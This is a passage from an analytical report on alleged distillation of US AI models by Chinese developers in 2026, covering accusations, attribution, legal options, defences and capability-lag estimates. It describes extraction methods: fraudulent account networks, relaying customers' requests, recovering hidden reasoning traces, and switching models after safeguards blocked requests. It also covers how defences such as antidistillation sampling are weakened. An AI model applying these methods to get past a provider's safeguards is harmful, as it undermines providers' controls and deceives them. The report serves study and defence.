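| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | none given | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | none given | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | none given | – | – |
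| SenseTime | none given | none given | – | – |

The September counts total about 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounts for most of them, but in July DeepSeek was sending requests at more than half of Alibaba's average rate. Anthropic doesn't explain how the 151 million relates to the 28.8 million it reported in June, so it would be a mistake to add the two figures.

Anthropic says Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request, making Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, and used the results to train three generations of its Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to build training environments for reinforcement learning and to help with research on model architecture. For those jobs, Alibaba's engineers would have been using Claude as a research assistant, without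 needing to train anything on its replies.

Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showing the customers Claude's replies. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period, then saved at least some of the exchanges as training material.

Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also recovered Claude's hidden reasoning traces. Claude's API returns a coded reference in place of the full trace, so that later requests in the same conversation can build on it. By Anthropic's account, the two companies saved these references, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into the original reasoning. According to The Stack's *Stolen valor*, outside researchers have demonstrated a similar trick and suggested that Moonshot and Z.AI may have used it.

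Other developers got their material less directly. Xiaomi took conversations between its own models and their users and replayed them through Claude. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. MiniMax set up a company, with no visible connection to itself, that resold access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that MiniMax wanted to record the traffic.

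Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot too, on 30 September. OpenAI described an effort, starting on 1 July, to make its models reveal their hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July it saw up to 16,000 requests using one technique, from more than 4,000 users, and it later found over 15,000 users with similar prompts. It had shut the effort down by 28 July. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that OpenAI wasn't sure everyone involved belonged to one group, but believed that people associated with Moonshot formed the core.

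Sixteen thousand requests is far fewer than Anthropic's counts. But complete reasoning traces are much more useful than ordinary replies, and Muennighoff and colleagues improved their student model considerably with only 1,000 of them. The dates cast more doubt than the small count on whether this effort helped train K3, a possibility Business Today raises. The requests peaked more than a week after K3's launch, so at most the first two weeks of the effort could have contributed.

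### What Chinese documents add

Reuters' November 2026 review of Chinese documents offers a different kind of evidence, because much of it comes from the people doing the distilling.

Besides the o1 project from section 1, The Straits Times describes two others. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then using the plans to train a smaller model to organise such teams. The second project is particularly relevant to automated research because organising agents is part of running a research project.

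These papers show beyond reasonable doubt that Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, trained models on the outputs of US models. They are much weaker evidence of secret campaigns, because the researchers described their work openly and named the teacher models. The o1 project used about 5,000 answers, while Anthropic's September counts total about 190 million exchanges. Most of the teacher models were also well behind the leading models by the time the papers appeared.

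The documents only partly support the agencies' view of the Chinese government's role. In January 2026, eight Chinese government bodies issued a policy package that encouraged distillation for industrial uses. Reuters found no instruction to distil American models. One Reuters source said Chinese developers have recently asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its outputs begins. Their questions suggest that Beijing had not already told them what it wanted.

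### How Anthropic traced the accounts

A distiller who buys access under a false name leaves traces that the provider can compare with other information. In its February post, Anthropic says it relied on IP addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and signs of shared infrastructure. Other companies had seen some of the same actors.

The strongest examples involve specific people or precise timing. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and that data in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and compared the timing with MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary business might also upgrade that quickly, but all of this evidence together would be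 hard to explain by chance.

Still, resellers make it difficult to assign each exchange to the right company. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed suspected distillation with requests from unrelated customers. In September Anthropic reported that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so attributing whole accounts to Alibaba would have overcounted its requests. A fixed instruction that appears in every request is a much better identifier than an account, and Anthropic found one in Alibaba's case. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions, but outsiders can't check how it divided the traffic.

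The agencies' advisory offers some support. It names five of the seven developers in Anthropic's September report, all but Xiaomi and SenseTime, and adds StepFun. This overlap is strong corroboration if the agencies used their own intelligence, but closer to repetition if they mostly relied on what US companies told them.

### What the counts leave out

No independent party has verified Anthropic's counts, and Anthropic has an interest in how they look. It competes with the companies it accuses. It also supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and its February post cites the campaigns as a reason to keep them. The counts could still be accurate, and a company with many business customers takes some risk in admitting that thousands of fraudulent accounts got past its defences.

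The counts also cover more than training examples. Moonshot's traffic included requests from customers who were waiting for an answer. Most of the exchanges Anthropic counted for Zhipu over ten days in June went to cleaning up reasoning Zhipu had already collected. Agents raise the counts further because an agent repairing a program may send a new request after every command it runs, so a single repair can take dozens of exchanges. A count of 23 million could therefore represent far fewer separate tasks.

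Some copying doesn't appear in the counts. Anthropic gives no number for SenseTime, which bought other people's transcripts, or for MiniMax's reselling business. It also can't count the accounts it failed to detect, so the growth in its counts since February could come from more copying, better detection or both. DeepSeek's count, for example, rose about 80-fold, from 150,000 to 12.1 million.

Even a perfect count would not show how much the outputs helped. A company might throw most of them away, or train on them and gain little. Anthropic says its own research found large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That makes a benefit plausible, but Anthropic chose the data and the student model for its experiment. Section 5 discusses how much of the Chinese developers' progress is due to distillation.

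### Teachers that came too late

The agencies' lists are easier to test than Anthropic's counts, because a model can't learn from one that doesn't exist yet. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024 and R1, which it built from V3's base model, in January 2025. It later released updates under both names, so the table gives the earliest version that could have been trained on each US model's outputs.

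| Teacher the agencies name | When it appeared | Earliest DeepSeek version that could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | the original V3 and R1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | the original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | spring 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1 update, six days later |
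| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The agencies also name "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI sold no models under exactly those names, so the agencies may mean GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

At least eight of the twelve teacher models came out after the original R1. Four of them (Grok 4, Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5) also came out after the May 2025 update to R1, so they could only have contributed to later versions of V3. Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the agencies' own period, which ends in mid-2025. The agencies may have used the names R1 and V3 for about a year's worth of DeepSeek's releases, or they may have listed every US model that DeepSeek used without checking which ones helped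 train which DeepSeek models.

The agencies' list is least helpful on the original accusation, that DeepSeek copied R1's reasoning from OpenAI. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the only named teachers that were certainly on sale in time for R1, and neither writes long reasoning traces. The list omits OpenAI's o1, the obvious candidate, although OpenAI had offered a preview of it since September 2024. DeepSeek could still have used o1, but nothing in the list contradicts what the company told Nature's referees.

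Other entries have similar problems. The agencies say MiniMax improved its M2 model in late 2025 with outputs from Gemini 3 Pro, but M2 came out in October and Gemini 3 Pro in November. The claim could still be right if it refers to a later version of M2. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, two names for the same Google model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away, so Moonshot would not have needed fraudulent accounts to use it.

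Anthropic's account of Alibaba has a smaller gap. Anthropic says the reasoning Alibaba collected from Opus 4.6 and 4.7 went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but its count covers May to July 2026, and Alibaba released the first Qwen 3.5 models in February. Alibaba might have started collecting before May, or used the material for later models in the Qwen 3.5 family.

### Could Kimi K3 have learned from Claude Fable 5?

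Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, 37 days later. Pre-training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes much longer than that, so Fable's answers could only have entered K3 in post-training, for which five weeks would be enough. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to train its student models. At the average rate that Anthropic reports for Moonshot, collecting that many exchanges would take a little over three days. The accusation could therefore be true, though Moonshot would have had to work quickly.

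More importantly, Anthropic's own report doesn't support the claim that Moonshot used Fable to train K3. Kratsios named Fable in July, and the agencies wrote in September that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. But when Anthropic described Moonshot's campaign that same month, it said the vast majority of the relayed requests in its ten-day example went to Opus, and it didn't mention Fable. It also said only one distillation case in the report involved Fable or its more powerful Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's, which targeted the model's cybersecurity skills. Zhipu gave up when Fable's safeguards got in the way, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's model.

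The two accounts may be compatible. Moonshot could have reached Fable through a cloud provider or bought transcripts from a reseller, and the agencies could know about that from sources Anthropic lacks. Anthropic also presented its cases as a selection, so it may have left this one out. But it had strong reason to report the copying of its best public model, and it was well placed to notice.

The fact that K3 calls itself Claude doesn't settle the matter. A model can learn to do this from web pages that contain Claude's answers, and a model trained on Opus would be as likely to do it as one trained on Fable. A simpler possibility is that if Moonshot was forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic says, some people who asked K3 for its name may have been talking to Claude. Moonshot had promised to publish K3's weights on 27 July, and tests on those weights would rule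 this out, because a copy running on someone else's computers can't forward questions to Anthropic.

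## What have developers and governments done to stop it?

Developers have forbidden distillation in their contracts, closed accounts, hidden their models' reasoning and begun to block requests that look like copying. Anthropic says, based on its own measurements, that its newest safeguards have cut the amount of reasoning that distillers extract from Claude by 90 to 99%. The US government has issued warnings and threatened sanctions, but by mid-October 2026 it had not blacklisted any Chinese developer for distillation.

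### Contracts and the law

If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, it broke Anthropic's terms, whichever Claude model the answers came from. AI companies tolerate distillation for smaller, less advanced systems, according to *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, an April 2026 Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Their terms forbid using it to replicate a leading model without permission. Cases in between are harder to judge. A shop that trains a small model on ChatGPT's replies to sort its customers' emails is clearly not competing with OpenAI, but a start-up that trains a coding assistant the same way might be as soon as it offers the assistant for sale.

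Anthropic refuses to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports. Without the rule on subsidiaries, a Chinese developer could sign up through an office in Singapore. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, developers still get around US companies' regional restrictions by sending requests through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which make the requests hard to trace. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of programmers.

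The usual penalty for breaking the terms is a closed account, which barely hinders a distiller if it has thousands of others. A provider could in principle sue and win damages, but it would have to identify the company behind the false names, persuade a court that it has authority over that company, and collect the money in China. A contract also binds only the parties to it, so a developer that buys a stranger's saved conversations with Claude may never have agreed to the terms.

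Copyright would bind such a buyer, but it probably doesn't cover a model's replies. US law protects only works with a human author, and the only person involved in a reply is usually the customer who wrote the prompt. A student model also mostly learns from the replies instead of republishing them, so even a valid copyright might not prevent distillation.

This argument is more awkward for AI developers because they have defended training their own models on other people's books and websites as fair use. A court that agreed would have little reason to give Claude's answers more protection than a novel. The companies' better argument is that distillers accept the terms of service and then break them, often under a false name. Critics can reply that many websites' terms also forbid automated copying.

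Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), a Chinese review of the American options, finds problems with the remaining laws too. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers, but US prosecutors struggle to pursue suspects who live abroad. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company would have trouble proving that its model's outputs gave a rival's model a particular ability. Ordinary replies are also hard to call secret, since the company sells them to anyone who pays. Hidden reasoning traces fit that law better, because the company takes steps to conceal them.

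### Controlling who can ask and what they see

With so little help from the courts, developers rely mainly on technical measures, most of which also cost honest customers something.

Identity checks make it harder to open accounts. In February Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. The checks also mean delays and paperwork for honest applicants. A front company with genuine documents still passes, and the reseller that MiniMax allegedly set up may well have had them.

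Developers can rarely identify a distiller from a single request, because a student revising for an exam might ask for the same proof. Patterns across many requests and accounts reveal more. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to compare what each subscriber pays with how much they use. They also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed, and for traffic on the scale of a large company. A start-up whose product has just become popular might show similar signs. For other customers, the main drawback is a loss of privacy, since the provider has to study how they behave.

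Distillers make these patterns harder to see by spreading requests over several providers and switching automatically when one blocks them. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had started sharing information to detect distillation, according to The Straits Times. Detection was still slow. The Alibaba campaign that Anthropic alleged in June ran for more than six weeks, from 22 April to 5 June, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026).

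Hiding reasoning traces and token probabilities also hurts honest users. If the model gives a wrong answer, a summary of its reasoning doesn't show them exactly where it went wrong, and without token probabilities, developers building on the model lose a way to judge how confident it is. Starting with Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped letting customers write the opening words of Claude's reply, which had helped them keep replies in a consistent format.

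Summaries may protect less than providers hope. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, trained small students on material they derived from the summaries and answers of three commercial models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the Claude and GPT models, they also obtained the full traces and trained comparison students on those. After reinforcement learning, both groups performed about equally well. The students had learned enough from the summaries to start solving harder problems, and reinforcement learning then made them more reliable.

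The experiments covered only mathematics, used student models of at most 3 billion parameters, and left out the companies' strongest models. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the accused developers went to considerable lengths in 2026 to recover full traces, which suggests that summaries do not serve just as well. Full traces may be more useful for larger models or for work harder than school and competition mathematics, or they may simply be more convenient.

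Classifiers are models that screen requests and block those that look like extraction attempts. They can also protect a single subject. Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards protected it but drove Zhipu to other models, as section 3 described. Those models were good enough for Zhipu to learn from. Anthropic says Zhipu used what it extracted from leading US models to develop GLM-5.3. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence then rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

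### Altering the answers

A provider can also let distillers collect its model's outputs but make that data worse for training. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) describes an example that was revealed when Claude Code's source code leaked. In some sessions, Anthropic's API silently added descriptions of fake tools to the model's instructions. A student model trained on records of those sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist.

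*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general method, which changes the teacher's sampling to favour tokens that are still plausible but would make a student worse if it trained on them.

The provider doesn't know which model a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy, as a stand-in. It picks a task to protect, such as mathematics, and calculates which small change to the proxy's weights would make the proxy worse at that task. It then keeps two copies of the proxy, one unchanged and one with the harmful change. For every token *a* that the teacher might write next, the provider compares the two copies:

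Δ(*a*) = [log *p*(*a*; worsened proxy) − log *p*(*a*; proxy)] / *ε*

Here *ε* is the size of the change. Δ is positive when the worsened copy assigns the token a higher probability than the unchanged copy does. Training on such a token moves a model's weights towards those of the worsened copy.

The provider could measure the harm directly by training the proxy on each candidate token and testing it again, but that would take a separate training step and a full test for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher generates a token. Savani and colleagues show that for very small training steps, comparing the two copies gives the same result. The provider then only has to run a small model twice for each token the teacher generates.

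The teacher then draws its next token with a probability proportional to

exp(log *p*(*a*) / *T* + *λ*Δ(*a*))

where *p* is the teacher's own probability and *T* is the temperature. The provider chooses *λ*, which sets the strength of the defence. At zero, the teacher samples as usual.

In section 2, the teacher gave "length" a probability of 0.90, "size" 0.08 and "count" 0.02. If *T* is 1 and *λ*Δ is 0 for "length", 1 for "size" and 3 for "count", the adjustment multiplies the three probabilities by about 1, 2.7 and 20. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become about 0.59, 0.14 and 0.26. The teacher now writes "count" about a quarter of the time instead of one time in fifty. A reader of that sentence would hardly mind, but in a long calculation the unlikely token might be a wrong number.

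Savani and colleagues tested the method on math problems with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. The student came from a different model family than the proxy, so the provider didn't need to guess which model the distiller was using. The teacher still solved 70% of the problems, but a student trained on its traces performed worse than one that hadn't been distilled. Raising the temperature did the same damage only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

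But honest customers receive the altered answers too. When the teacher's accuracy stays above 70%, the method cuts the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. A model that normally solves 90 problems in 100 would then solve 72 and make nearly three times as many mistakes, which few customers would pay for.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend altering replies subtly, and only for suspected distillers, so that most customers would notice nothing. But if the provider wrongly suspects a customer, that customer would get slightly wrong answers without warning and might act on them. An outright refusal would do that customer less harm. The agencies also say that Chinese developers check the quality of the replies they collect to detect such countermeasures.

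In later tests, antidistillation sampling gave much less protection. The original experiment assumed a distiller who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues repeated it with the same models and problems, but assumed a distiller who makes a modest extra effort to collect and clean the replies. The defence cut the student's accuracy by 40% in the original experiment but by only a few percent in the repeat.

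Any defence that makes the replies worse has a related problem. An honest customer who gets a wrong answer will ask again, and if the provider allows this, distillers can do it too.

Javaheri and colleagues tested whether the damage lasts. They altered a small teacher's traces at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. Students trained on these traces did worse at first. After reinforcement learning, though, those from the two milder settings performed almost as well as a student trained on unaltered traces, and better than a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. Only the harshest setting did lasting damage to students, and it also made the teacher nearly useless to all its users. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service.

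Their result may not apply to research planning. Reinforcement learning repaired the student models because a program could check every answer, but no program can check whether an experiment was worth running. Altered answers might therefore do more lasting harm to a model's ability to plan research. Neither group tested a skill that a program can't check.

A gentler option is for a provider to embed a statistical pattern, or watermark, in its model's replies and later look for signs of it in a rival's model. The watermark need not make the replies noticeably worse, and it could supply the proof that trade-secret law requires. However, it can reveal distillation only after it has happened, and rephrasing the replies often destroys the watermark.

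### Anthropic's results from October 2026

On 12 October, Anthropic published figures on how well its combined defences work against real distillers, which small academic experiments can't show. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company says distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens from Claude than before. It compares the strength of these defences to that of the safeguards that keep Claude from helping to build biological weapons.

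Part of the system targets the trick from section 3, in which distillers allegedly recovered Claude's hidden reasoning in new conversations. Anthropic now separates reasoning more strictly between conversations and accounts. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) explains that a feature called "preserved thinking" also stops customers from editing a conversation's history. Some developers had edited histories for innocent reasons, such as shortening them, and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that several had to change their software.

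A two-stage classifier then looks for attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic says it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. If that rate applies to each request separately, it could affect agents more often, since they may make many requests per job. At a rate of exactly 0.1%, and with independent errors, an agent that needs 50 requests to finish a job would have about a 5% chance of at least one wrongful block.

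Anthropic also bans and limits persistent offenders, and since 24 September it has charged for some requests that it blocks, even when Claude produces no answer. The charge makes repeated probing expensive, but honest customers may also pay for requests that Anthropic blocks by mistake. The company says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them within two hours of the start of a campaign, which is much faster than six weeks.

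These measures cost Anthropic money as well. It says it turned away several trillion tokens of paid traffic. At the price used in section 2, $25 per million tokens, each trillion tokens would have brought in $25 million, or less if much of the traffic was cheaper input text.

Even a 99% drop might leave a large campaign with useful material. Anthropic attributes a campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. If a campaign that size shrank by 90 to 99%, between 1.5 and 15 million exchanges would remain. Not every exchange yields a usable trace, but the student models in section 2 improved a great deal on far fewer examples.

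The figure also covers only extraction that Anthropic can detect. If some distillers have switched to methods the company doesn't recognise, the true drop is smaller. Anthropic acknowledges it doesn't know how long the safeguards will keep working against new techniques.

The safeguards also concentrate on hidden reasoning. Claude's final answers, code and tool commands still have to reach the customer, and Anthropic reported no comparable drop for those. They include the agent records that a developer of research agents would most want.

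OpenAI hasn't published a similar percentage for its own models. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects the US companies' defences to affect some Chinese developers' interim releases first. Section 5 examines this claim.

### Warnings and sanctions from Washington

The White House memo of 23 April 2026 focused more on helping US AI companies than on punishing those who distill their models. According to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, the administration planned to tell the companies about foreign distillation attempts, help them coordinate, and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. Lawfare called this governmental fist-shaking and doubted that it would frighten Chinese developers.

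Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named specific penalties on 23 July, a day after Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) quotes him as writing that, where covert distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List is the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. US companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to anyone on it, and the department usually refuses.

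According to Zhou, the US government had not used the list against distillation by 15 October. A month later, a student political review at Brown University was still calling for it to do so. The inaction may have more to do with trade than with evidence. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the list in 2025, but the Commerce Department held off. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes the delay to the administration's wish to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. The US had gone longer without adding a company to the list than at any time in more than a decade.

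The case against DeepSeek in 2025 had grounds other than distillation. A State Department official had said that the company supported China's military and tried to get restricted chips through shell companies. If those accusations did not lead to a listing, an accusation of distillation alone might not either, at least while the United States and China were negotiating. The April memo appeared a few weeks before President Trump's trip to Beijing, and distillation was again a source of friction before his planned meeting with Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen in November.

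In April, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would order the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy US models. The government would then have to consider putting them on the Entity List or imposing sanctions under a 1977 law on economic emergencies. The draft also encourages a centre where companies can share information about distillation. In an accompanying report, the House China committee also recommended that the Justice Department consider prosecutions.

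The bill's progress is partly unclear. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in April, as Sokhansanj notes in a commentary first published by Lawfare. Huxiu said in July that the House had passed it, but may have confused this with the committee's vote. The bill was apparently not yet law on 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the federal government to pass it.

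Hansen argues that the law would give the US more time to develop its models safely. Sokhansanj wants policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes to the threat before they add restrictions. Both positions depend on how much of a Chinese developer's progress comes from distillation, which is unknown. If most of it does, stopping distillation would give the US a good deal more time, but if little does, the law would mostly add burdens.

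A second, much milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. A Republican and a Democrat introduced it on 22 October, and it went to the House science committee. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that the institute would have 180 days to start talking to companies but no deadline for finishing the standards. The definition matters because enforcing a sanctions law requires some way to tell a covert copying campaign from a customer who trains a small model for its own use.

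Sanctions would also do less to slow automated research than to reduce sales. Zhou describes Washington's approach as a combination of technical defences, bans on official purchases of Chinese models, and support for American competitors. Purchase bans reduce what a developer can earn from a distilled model but don't stop it from using the model to speed up its own research. An Entity List designation would affect that research more if it cut the developer off from chips. The government has acted more firmly on computing power than on distillation itself, with new rules that section 8 covers.

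Beijing has not made a rule against distilling rival models, and its regulators made no concrete promises at the July talks in Chengdu. Any such rule would have to distinguish forbidden copying from the industrial distillation that the government encourages.

### Copying that these measures miss

Most of these defences don't stop developers from buying conversation logs. A programmer in Berlin might pay for Claude, use it to repair a program and later sell the transcript to a data vendor. Because the programmer did want the program repaired, the requests look ordinary, and Anthropic has no reason to block the account or alter the answers. The developer that eventually buys the transcript never contacts Anthropic. By Anthropic's account, SenseTime got its material in roughly this way.

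Uren argues that the US will not beat what he calls the distillation ecosystem. Closing accounts isn't enough, because there is also a market in transcripts. Providers could forbid customers to sell their conversations, but to enforce the ban they would have to find out what thousands of people do with text saved on their own computers.

New safeguards also don't affect replies that have already been collected. A developer that saved millions of exchanges before October 2026 can still combine them with its own data and train each new model on them. The exchanges become less valuable as newer models overtake the one that produced them, but this happens slowly for basic skills such as finding bugs or using a command line.

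A distiller that uses logs can't choose the questions, so it gets many routine requests and few that target a particular weakness in its student model. It also doesn't get the full reasoning trace if the provider hid it from the original customer. But a transcript of a programmer working with a coding agent also contains corrections from someone who knows what the program is supposed to do. A distiller that asked Claude to solve invented problems wouldn't get those corrections.

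## How much of the followers' progress comes from distillation?

Nobody has separated the effect of distillation from everything else Chinese developers do well. The evidence suggests that training on rival models' outputs helps them finish post-training sooner and more cheaply, but it doesn't establish that distillation accounts for most of their progress. The amount of progress to explain is also uncertain, because independent estimates of their lag in 2026 range from about three to ten months.

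### Measuring the lag

Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from China, so these estimates also roughly indicate how far Chinese developers trail American ones.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it measured how long it had been since the best closed model scored no higher than the best open-weight model available that day. The lag averaged four months, compared with three in an earlier Epoch AI analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

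The average lag depends on what counts as catching up. Scores on the index are estimates, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It treated an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, higher than GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but lower than Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). Under Epoch AI's rule, K2.6 could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, because the difference might be noise. If an open model had to score higher than a closed one, the average lag would be six months.

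For Kimi K3, the choice of definition matters even more. Moonshot launched it seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that K3's benchmark results, taken at face value, would mean that it had caught up, but argues against reading them that way. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Washington think tank SCSP, puts K3 at 158 on Epoch AI's index and Fable 5 at 163. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 12 weeks before K3, scored about 158 in Epoch AI's May figures. If the two sets of figures are comparable, K3's lag was just under three months.

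K3 looks further behind when the gap is measured in points. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a five-point gap is about five months of progress at that pace. The two estimates differ because the leading score jumped between April and June. Such a jump doesn't affect a lag measured by finding the older model that a follower has matched until the follower catches up with it.

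The choice of tests matters too, as shown by the results for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu released on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it on several subjects in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a general index from the company Artificial Analysis.

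| Tests of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's own comparison on coding | between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 3 weeks to 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (UK institute) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks (US institute) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All subjects (US institute) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
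| Simulated network attack (UK institute) | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

The two British results come from tasks of different lengths. Each of the 70 short tasks tests a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. The simulated attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. It also considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence, because it has far fewer of them.

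Followers narrowed the gap on AISI's hacking tests. Open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind, while the two AISI tested in 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were four to seven months behind. AISI warns that these results don't predict how soon open models will match the jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, Zhipu's successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on a different hacking index.

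### Public tests and unpublished ones

The developers' own figures usually show a shorter lag than independent tests do. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 was about as capable as US models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it was about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it didn't pick the ones on which V4 did badly.

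CAISI combines test results in much the same way as examiners compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model *i* an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and looks for the values that best fit all the results under this formula:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)))

It then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

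V4 could hardly have been trained for two of the tests on which it fell furthest behind GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps mostly private, V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The gap was only seven points on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of software repair.

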